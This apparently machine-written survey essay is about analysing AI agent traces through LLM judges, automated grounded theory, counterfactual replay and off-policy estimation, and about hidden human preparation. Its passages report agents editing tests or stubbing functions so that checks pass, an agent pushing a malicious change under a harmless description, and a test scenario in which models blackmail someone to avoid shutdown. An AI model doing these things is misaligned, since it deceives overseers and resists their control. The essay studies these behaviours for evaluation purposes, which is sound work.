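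The researchers answer three objections to log analysis, including that well-made benchmarks would not need it. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The airline results support them, since a widely used benchmark turned out to have faults in half its tasks. Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that relied on a quirk of the test may not recur. This reply works less well for agents already in use, where the outcome is the work itself. But a company that changes its model or harness still needs to know why the old combination succeeded.

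The hardest objection is that the judges are also language models, so they need checking too, and running them is expensive. The researchers reply that looking for one behaviour in a given text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a judge reads each transcript only a few times. That is plausible, but about a third of GPT-5's flags in their own table were wrong. They claim only that judges provide a useful signal, and the table supports that as long as people check the flags.

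### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the judge and how common the behaviour is. Suppose the company's repair agent changes a test to make it pass in 1% of 10,000 runs. A judge flags 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the other runs (its specificity).

| | Agent changed the test | Agent did not | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
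| Runs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, checking them all takes 97.5 hours. That is still much less time than reading all 10,000 runs, and it may be worth it for a serious behaviour. The ten missed cases are harder to find, because someone reading unflagged runs at random would have to go through about 940 to find one.

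The airline figures looked better than this partly because half the tasks were faulty. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. At the same error rates, about 18% of its flags would have been right if one task in ten had been faulty.

The share of runs flagged is also a poor estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. The judge flags 5.85% of the runs, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct this by adding the specificity to the flagged share, subtracting 1, and dividing by the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1. Here that gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 1%. But if the analyst assumes a specificity of 96% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. An assumed specificity of 94% gives a negative rate. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-labelled runs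 in which the behaviour did not occur.

Flags for common behaviour are much more reliable. If the agent rereads its edited file in 60% of runs, the same judge raises 5,400 correct flags and 200 false ones, so about 96% are right. Judges of this quality are therefore better at describing what an agent usually does than at finding rare misconduct, although most published work on them concerns misconduct and failure.

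Which of the judge's errors matter depends on the purpose. *Log analysis is necessary* gives the example of a search for coding agents that delete a database. A reader can dismiss a false alarm quickly, so the judge should be set to miss as few cases as possible. In a study of whether a habit makes success more likely, false alarms and misses both matter, because either can bias the comparison.

### Categories that nobody chose in advance

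Scoring traces with a rubric reveals only what the rubric's writers thought to ask about. Social scientists face the same limit with interviews. In the 1960s, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory, a method for deriving categories from the material. Researchers label passages, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories against new material until it adds nothing new, a point called saturation. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) automates this method for agents and applies it to more than 7,500 traces.

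AutoTraceGT divides the work among four agents. The first reads one trace and attaches short labels, each with the steps it covers and a quotation. The second groups the labels from a batch of traces into categories. It marks each category as coming from successful runs, failed runs or both, so the method can be used to study ordinary success. The third compares each batch with the existing categories, then adds, merges or splits categories. When two rounds in a row add fewer new categories than a set threshold, the fourth writes an account of how the categories relate to each other.

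Lu and colleagues compared the resulting categories with failure types that experts had listed by hand from about 500 traces for each of three benchmarks. They used GPT-5 to check whether two categories matched.

| Benchmark | Human failure types | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Precision | Expert explanations of single runs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
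| GAIA (research questions) | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

Recall here is the share of failure types identified by people that AutoTraceGT also found. These figures show how much the two lists overlap. None of the columns measures agreement between coders, which would mean that a person and AutoTraceGT gave the same label to the same passage. Another model judged which types matched. The percentages also don't fit the counts beside them, since no whole number of 15 types makes 75.0%, so Lu and colleagues may have counted in some other way.

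AutoTraceGT also produced categories that the experts' lists lacked. In one, from GAIA, agents announced a change of plan and then did not carry it out. This resembles the skipped steps that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in coding sessions, so the category is probably real. A low precision score may therefore mean either that some categories are spurious or that the experts missed real ones.

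Saturation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lu and colleagues told the third agent to merge a new category into an existing one whenever they were compatible. Merging alone slows the growth of the list, and it could hide a rare but distinct way of succeeding inside a broader category. Their better evidence comes from repeated runs on separate sets of traces, in which categories from the same benchmark and model resembled one another much more than categories from different ones. This shows that the method is consistent, though it could still overlook the same thing every time.

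### People who check the model's reading

Most of these methods end with a person checking a model's work, but people can disagree too. In the airline benchmark, the researchers and the Amazon team disagreed on nine of 50 tasks (82% agreement, Cohen's kappa 0.64), although both had a written policy and an answer key. The model judges GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had kappas of 0.44 and 0.60 with the researchers, so Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them almost as well as the Amazon team did.

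The judges' first list may have influenced the manual check, which the researchers did afterward. Someone who has just read a fluent explanation of why a task is faulty may find it hard to see the task as sound. The Amazon check gives some reassurance because it was separate and flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

The Hugging Face investigators often had to rely on the analysis agents' summaries, because short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text. In one case, an agent had sent a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint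 of whichever agent it was analyzing. They also note that the same model had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents, and that they could not be sure of noticing if it misled them.

Dubois and colleagues advise making the judge quote the passage behind each label, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. A reader can then confirm that the passage exists, but still has to open the transcript to learn whether it is typical of the run or whether the agent corrected itself ten steps later.

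Knowing how a run ended also changes how people read it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Someone reading the tenth repair, in which the agent submitted its patch without a test, would probably call that careless if the patch had broken the billing program. If the patch had worked, the same reader might call it efficient or not notice the missing test.

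One remedy is to hide the outcome until the reader has written down a judgement. The airline study's judges did not receive the result of the agent's submission, but they could infer it because the rubric concerned failed runs. Hiding the outcome is also difficult when the trace ends with a passing test or an apology from the agent. The reader could instead see the run one step at a time and write down what the agent should do next before seeing what it did. This takes longer per run, so a team could do it only for a small sample, which would need to include both successful and failed runs.

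## Options the agent did not take

A trace contains only what happened. At each step of the test repair, the agent could have done something else, and the trace omits that alternative for one of four reasons.

| Missing option | Example in the repair | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| An action the model might have sampled | Editing `invoice.py` before running the test | Saved token probabilities, or new runs from the same point |
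| An action the model considered and dropped | Changing the expected total in the test to 10.49 | The model's written reasoning, if anyone kept it |
| An action that the tools or permissions ruled out | Asking the developer how the company rounds its invoices | The harness's settings |
| An action nobody thought of | Perhaps a setting in the accounting system that makes the calculation unnecessary | Nowhere in the records |

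Actions that the agent's setup rules out are easy to overlook because the trace usually shows no refused attempt. If the harness has no tool for messaging the developer, the model doesn't try to call one. The trace may list the available tools, but not the ones left out of the setup. An engineer who suspects that a missing tool mattered can add it and run the agent again. Finding an action that nobody thought of takes a source outside the records, such as a colleague who has fixed the same bug in another way.

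### What one run's record can give

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. Some providers return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few likely alternatives, which the harness can store. If the probabilities for the name of the second tool in the repair were 0.94 for `test` and 0.05 for `edit`, an engineer would know that the agent had about a 5% chance of editing first.

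*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that swapping a single token for a probable alternative that the model did not choose can change the whole outcome. For example, a model asked for the current British head of state may give one answer after writing that the year is 2021 and another after writing that it is 2024.

The saved token probabilities may come from a point after the model made its choice. If the reasoning before a tool call ends with "I'll run the test first", `test` will have a probability close to 1, even if the model could easily have written a different plan a hundred tokens earlier. The probabilities also can't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

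Options that the model considered and dropped appear only in its written reasoning, and providers often withhold some or all of it. Even complete reasoning can omit what drove a choice. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the reasoning, cut off after each sentence in turn, into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the unmentioned hint had shaped the reasoning throughout.

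Reasoning can also contain statements that had little influence on what the model did. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Removing sentences about self-preservation, and keeping the idea from returning later in the reasoning, barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan changed it more. The experiments used openly available models from 2025 and earlier, so newer models may write more complete reasoning. Still, a model may mention and reject an option that was never a serious possibility, and it may fail to mention others that were.

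### Running the agent again

Sampling the same model call many times is the most direct way to find out what else the agent might have done. It requires only the stored input and the same version of the model. No tool has to run, so the method works even if the files or customers involved have since changed. An alternative with a 5% probability would appear about five times in a hundred samples. The samples give an estimate of how likely each next step was, but finding out where a step leads requires letting the agent continue.

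Complete runs of the same task often end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setting, for 60,000 runs in total. Runs of the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results varied even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token, because the servers that run models introduce small numerical differences. One combination, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, including 15.5% that it solved all five times. For the other 37.4%, five attempts would include both successes and failures, so a single trace would show only one of two ordinary outcomes.

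Widely used commercial agents also vary from run to run, though perhaps less. In data from *Before the First Edit?* (2026), two runs of the same programming task received different grades in 144 of 1,110 pairs (about 13%) for Claude Code and 158 of 1,110 (about 14%) for Codex.

To study a single step, researchers restart the agent from a point in the middle of a run and compare the results with restarts from the step before. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, did this with agents that had to find which files in a program needed changing. They replayed from 190 points in 38 tasks, using eight continuations for each estimate. The 1,901 replays took 12.7 hours. About 5% of the steps appeared to change the outcome, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. After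 adjusting for average success, the task explained 64% of the variation between continuations, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

Single steps may still matter. At half of the points, all eight continuations scored the same, so the method could detect only large effects. If testing first raised a repair's chance of success from 60% to 70%, it would take about 350 continuations from each of the two points to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could afford this for one important decision, but not for every step of every run.

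Reading the trace takes much less work, but it isn't a reliable substitute. He and colleagues also asked a language model to name the step that decided the outcome, first without showing it the steps after the one it was judging, then with them. With the later steps visible, the model's choice moved later in 59 of 70 runs and stayed the same in 10. The average shift was about half the length of the run. The runs were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from what the model could see.

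At some steps, the agent takes the same action in every sample, so researchers have to supply the alternative themselves. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several corrections to a step in a failed run, then re-executes everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction leads to success. This method tests only the alternatives the model proposes, and it can identify a harmless step as responsible by chance. If the later steps would succeed 30% of the time regardless of the action at this step, three corrections would produce at least one success 66% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this error by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes, though its checks so far use synthetic cases.

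### Restoring the conditions of the original run

A restart is informative only if it begins from the same conditions as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference came from the environment. Five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once it was included, all 24 matched. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing grades would not have exposed the fault. They recommend first restoring a run unchanged and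 checking it against the original, a step missing from the earlier methods they reviewed.

Models make random choices that outside engineers often can't control. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, restarted a coding agent 106 times from saved points in 12 tasks, and the software gave them no way to hold the model's random choices constant. In one comparison, the later of two saved points preserved 41.8 seconds more of the original work, but the agent took about as long to finish from it (100.6 seconds) as from the earlier one (99.5 seconds). They conclude that the agent works out its solution again instead of replaying it. So if an engineer changes one step and the run then succeeds, that single success may have nothing to do with the change.

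Once the agent has affected the outside world, restoring the original conditions may be impossible. The repair is an easy case because version control still has the old files. A refund is harder, because an agent rerun the next day will either find the refund already made or pay the customer twice. Reusing the recorded tool results works only briefly, since a different path soon leads to a call that the original run never made. A language model could invent the missing reply, but the outcome would then depend partly on that invention. He and colleagues therefore actually executed every substituted action.

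Systems that restore whole runs control everything the agent interacts with. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with an environment it manages. In *SPROUT* (2026), each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine, the harness forbids background processes, and every branch writes to a separate copy of the disk. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) can include the customer in its snapshots because the customer is simulated. These methods suit tests and self-contained programming, but they are much less useful for everyday work that involves live databases and other people, where an engineer usually has only the records of what the agent chose.

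### Estimating from logged choices

If the agent sometimes edited first and sometimes tested first, its past runs contain some evidence about both. Statisticians estimate how a new way of choosing would have performed from a log of old choices with the inverse-propensity estimate:

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *y*ᵢ is the outcome of run *i* (1 for success, 0 for failure), *a*ᵢ is the action the agent took and *x*ᵢ is the situation it faced. The new policy would take that action with probability π, and the old one took it with probability μ. Dividing by μ corrects for uneven sampling, as the weights do for a tail-sampled archive.

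Suppose the log has 1,000 repairs. The agent tested before editing in 950 and edited first in the other 50, and 40 of those 50 succeeded. The new policy is always to edit first, so π is 1 for the 50 runs and 0 for the rest. If the agent had a 5% chance of editing first in every run, μ is 5% for the 50 runs and each of the 40 successes counts as 20. The estimated success rate of the new policy is then 40 × 20 / 1,000, or 80%.

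Treating the 50 runs as a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. The formula as written has a wider margin, about ±24 points, because the number of edit-first runs also varies by chance. With 60 edit-first runs and the same success rate, the formula would give 96%. Dividing by the actual number of edit-first runs removes this problem.

If the agent's choice depended on how hard the bug was, a wider margin would not cover the resulting bias. Suppose half the bugs were easy and half were hard, and the agent edited first mostly on the easy ones.

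| Bugs | Runs | Agent edited first | Successes among these | True probability of editing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 8% |
| Hard | 500 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 5% on average |

Always editing first would succeed on 90% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, or 65% overall. The formula gives this figure if it uses each run's own probability of editing first, which is 8% for easy bugs and 2% for hard ones: (36/0.08 + 4/0.02) / 1,000 = 65%. The margin grows to about ±16 points because the result for hard bugs rests on ten runs. Using the average probability of 5% for every run gives 80%, and more data won't correct this overestimate.

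A method that seems to predict success from an attempt can be picking up only the difficulty of the problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined 192,000 attempts at problems by DeepSeek-R1. A measure of difficulty that ignored the attempt ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 87% of the time. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from the first four tokens. It ranked pairs correctly 85% of the time across problems, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when both attempts were at the same problem.

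With agents, it is possible in principle to know the true probabilities. He and colleagues point out that a model's choice depends only on its input and random sampling. If the log has the complete input, hidden difficulty can't have influenced the choice except through that input. But the log is incomplete if the harness shortened the conversation without recording what it dropped. Someone also has to measure the probabilities by resampling each of the 50 edit-first inputs. A hundred samples would include a choice with a probability of 2% only about twice, which is too few for a reliable weight. It is simpler to have the harness pick the order at random in a small share of runs and record the probabilities it used, though some repairs will be worse if editing first is a bad idea.

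The method also requires full support, meaning that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) defines this as μ being above zero wherever π is. If the agent never asked the developer about rounding, the company could learn no more about the results of asking from a million runs than from ten. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that logs contain no information about the reward from actions never chosen.

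*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes three ways to compare policies when the agent never tried some actions. Analysts can leave those actions out of the comparison, extrapolate their results from other data, or consider only new policies that stay close to the old one. Only extrapolation gives an estimate for an untried action, and the estimate is only as good as the assumption that the action resembles those in the data. The problem is worse for long sequences of actions. If a new policy differs from the old one at ten steps, and the agent chose the new policy's action half the time at each, only about one run in 1,024 would match the new policy throughout.

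### Fire commanders who did not compare options

All of this assumes that the agent had a set of options at each step. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that decisions always work this way. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. In 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as typical and did what such situations usually call for. The officers compared options in only 18 cases, or less than 12%, and eight of those came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station.

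Most officers didn't think they had made decisions at all. They usually couldn't name alternatives when asked, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the resulting model's central claim is that experience lets people generate a plausible option as the first one they consider. A list of the options an officer did not take would therefore mostly reflect the interviewer's thinking.

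The study relied on memory, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. But they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when they found no comparison, so they are less likely to have steered the officers towards recognition.

The objection applies only partly to a model that samples its actions. A commander's alternatives were hypothetical, and nobody could restart the fire to see what else the commander might have done. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and anyone with the same model and the stored input can measure how often it would edit first. In this sense the alternatives exist whether or not they appear in the model's reasoning. But they are possible outcomes of a random process, and a 5% chance of editing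 first is no evidence that the model weighed the two orders.

A model that takes the same action in every sample is more like the commander, so there is little point in asking which options it rejected. Klein and colleagues' other question, about which cues the officers had recognised, is more useful. A study by He and colleagues found some evidence that agents follow cues too. When an agent turned to a file or other item for the first time, an earlier tool result had mentioned it 69% of the time. The most recent result alone predicted the next item much better than the links between the program's files did.

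Engineers can test what prompted an action by changing the stored input instead of the action. In the repair, they could replace the message that the program returned 10.49 with one giving 12.49 and sample the next step a hundred times. If the agent still edits line 48 in the same way, the size of the error did not prompt the edit. This test needs no restored files or log of rejected options, but the engineers have to guess which part of the input to change.

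## Human work before and around the run

In the test repair, the agent edited line 48 after the program returned 10.49 where the test expected 10.50. The trace doesn't show why 10.50 was the right total. Suppose the invoice lists three items at 3.498 each. The total is 10.50 if the company rounds each line to 3.50, but 10.49 if it rounds only the sum, 10.494. Before the run began, a person had to find out which rule the company uses, because under the other rule the program would have been right and the test wrong.

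### What preceded the first logged step

The run itself lasted 48 seconds. An ordinary history around it might look like this.

| When | Human work | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The developer looks through four billing bugs and picks the clearest one for the agent | Nowhere |
| Monday | Asks an accountant whether the company rounds each line or only the sum | Chat messages |
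| Monday | Writes `test_total`, which expects 10.50 | Version control |
| Monday | Fills a test database with invented customers | Version control, if the developer saved the script |
| Tuesday, 9:20 | Gives the agent write access to a copy of the program, but not to real invoices | Access settings |
| Tuesday, 9:35 | Stops a first run in which the agent changed the expected total to 10.49 | The trace of that run, if anyone kept it |
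| Tuesday, 9:50 | Adds a rule to the project's instruction file that agents must not change expected totals | Version control |
| Tuesday, 10:03 to 10:41 | Reads the patch, tries an invoice by hand, merges | Version control, for the merge only |
| Wednesday | Finds the same error in credit notes and corrects it by hand | Version control, with no link to the run |

Most of this work left a record somewhere, but no shared identifier connects the records to the run. If the harness stored the model's full input, the trace would contain the new rule about expected totals, but not the failed run that prompted it. Someone with only the second run's trace would see that the agent left the test alone, and might credit the model's judgement.

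Sociologists call much of this articulation work, which means fitting tasks, people and equipment together so that they add up to a finished job. Anselm Strauss, who studied hospital wards with several colleagues, wrote about it in the 1980s. He argued that any division of labour creates such work, because somebody has to arrange the pieces and rearrange them when something goes wrong.

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that whether work is visible depends on who is looking and which indicators they use. An employer may see a domestic worker every day and still overlook what the worker does. Articulation work is especially easy to miss because formal descriptions of a job leave it out. When the indicators are tool calls, they show the agent's 48 seconds but not the accountant's answer.

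Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied what a machine's record of its users leaves out. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Her transcripts put the actions the machine could register, such as button presses, in one column and those it could not, such as the users' conversation, in another. The help system compared the registered actions with a built-in plan, and it misinterpreted users who did the expected thing for an unexpected reason. Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource people draw on while they act, and that it can't determine in advance what they will do. If that also holds for instructions to agents, people will have to keep revising those instructions as runs go wrong.

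These authors studied people, long before today's agents, and their concepts don't show how much human work surrounds a typical run.

### How often people step in

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who gave a number, 68% said their agent takes ten or fewer steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample came largely from conferences, courses and the researchers' own networks. The survey closed in October 2025, and companies may have loosened their limits since.

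The interviews show that people settle much of the work before an agent starts. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of subtasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. A process map of its runs would be very regular, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the agent chose the order. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data to test their agents. One of them also restricted its agent to writing bug reports, so engineers had to make any changes to the live system. People often check the work afterwards too. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on human evaluation.

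Usage records show this work in more detail, but for fewer products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical turn, meaning a stretch of work before the agent stops or a person interrupts, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 earlier sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision.

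People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, and the agent asked for missing credentials or access in 12% of its own stops. If a developer grants that access beforehand, the run doesn't stop for it. Thorough preparation therefore makes an agent look more autonomous in its trace, although a person has done the same work earlier.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for users rated as experts on the task, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as a passing test, 15% of the time,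 compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above.

This difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value. But the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the judgements of success. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the reverse, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't observe what happened to the work later or what users had planned before typing.

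Longer tasks still involve people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The two claims are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more modestly compares the system to a parallel execution layer around human researchers.

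The intervention rate doesn't measure how much the interventions contributed, since a person may step in where a run would have recovered anyway. It also doesn't show that the other successful runs involved no human work. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

### Instruction files

Instruction files are among the easiest kinds of preparation to study because many are public. Developers write them, usually under names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to tell agents about a project's structure, test commands and coding rules. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes them as a persistent memory that spares developers from repeating the same rules in every session. Its research team first analysed 253 files and later expanded the collection to 2,303 files from 1,925 projects, according to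 *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the team sorted the contents into 16 categories.

Writing the files takes work, but it is unclear whether they help. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* summarises an ETH Zurich study in which the files tended to reduce success on programming tasks and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 runs. The way the agents received the files made no measurable difference to correctness, and the tests ruled out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed at designing and wiring up the code, a skill the files couldn't supply.

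These results suggest that not all human preparation matters, but they cover only one kind. Every task in Khatri's study came from a real project and had tests to grade it, so other people had already done much of the preparation. Such tests also don't measure everything a rule is meant to do, such as stopping an agent from deleting a colleague's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of these files and maintaining them like configuration, which is sensible given the conflicting evidence.

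### The port of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The agents took 11 days, with up to 64 working at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) also describes how much he did himself.

Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Sumner then had agents work out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and he read over the result. He tried the process on three files before attempting all 1,448.

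The full run still went wrong. About two minutes in, agents working in the same folder began undoing one another's changes with version-control commands, and Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so Sumner added a rule for the agents that reviewed the code. For most of the 11 days he watched the runs, read their output and had Claude change the instructions. This largely fits Suchman's account, since the guide could not cover in advance how dozens of agents would interfere with one another.

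Some of the most important preparation happened years before the port. Bun's tests contain about a million assertions, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could check the Rust version as well as the Zig one. Sumner had also translated a JavaScript tool from Go to Zig by hand when he started Bun, and that experience led him to translate everything at once. The port's traces would include test results but not the work that went into the tests.

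According to the blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, readers who found the guide online complained, and Sumner replied on 5 May that there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The project merged the code nine days later. Sumner writes that he changed his mind after a few days, when much of the test suite was passing. A trace from 5 May could not have shown whether the run was an experiment or the real port, because Sumner, who was in charge, had not decided.

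Commentators have since been more favourable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, so most of the 11 days went to making the code compile and pass the tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls the port "extremely sophisticated" agentic engineering. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which is good evidence that the port is in use. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release Anthropic model, so he has an interest in making agents look good. His accounts of crashes and false starts don't obviously serve that interest.

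### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* reported that Claude had found the system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting new examples of such enzymes. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report, adds that the prompt didn't mention repeats and that the agent called the stretch of DNA "spectacular" in its log.

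Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told reporters that his group had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says the group had found the key RNA molecules and the partner protein more than a year earlier. The group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

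NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

The agents' traces could settle part of this dispute. If Anthropic kept the full input to each model call, a search would show whether any agent had read text from Copenhagen during the 21 hours, but not what the model had learned in training. Whether the agent noticed the repeats independently of Mestre's group, as Anthropic says, or Mestre's suspicion is correct, the trace could show an agent reading a string of letters and writing that it sees a pattern. An outside investigator would need to inspect the training data, which Anthropic holds, to tell these cases apart.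 Independent rediscovery seems more likely on the evidence so far, but that evidence rests on the company's word.

The claim about high-level direction may be accurate for the search itself, but it doesn't cover the work people did in researching the enzyme beforehand, building the database and running the experiments that followed.

### What goes wrong when autonomy is read from a trace

An agent's results can depend heavily on human work, even when the trace contains many actions by the agent and few by people. Suppose the repair agent fixes 80 of 100 bugs when developers prepare the tests and access, 40 when they don't, and that preparation alone fixes none. The company would lose 40 repairs without the preparation and all 80 without the agent. Those losses add up to 120, more than the number of repairs, so simple subtraction can't divide the credit. The agent made all 80 successful edits,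 but counting them only shows who edited the files, not how much credit the agent deserves for the repairs.

The larger practical error is to expect the same success rate where nobody has done the preparation. Suppose a developer goes through 400 bugs, gives the agent the 100 that look suitable, and sees it fix 80. The archive shows an 80% success rate. A second company with a similar mix of 400 bugs buys the same agent, with the same model and harness, and assigns it all of them. If the agent fixes 80 of the 100 suitable bugs and 30% of the other 300, it fixes 80 + 90 = 170, or 42.5%.

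Discarding abandoned attempts inflates the rate in a similar way. If each run succeeds half the time and a developer starts again up to twice after a failure, 87.5% of bugs end in a successful run. A company that keeps only the last run for each bug would record that figure as the agent's success rate. The archive would also have no record of the developer recognising the failures and restarting the runs.

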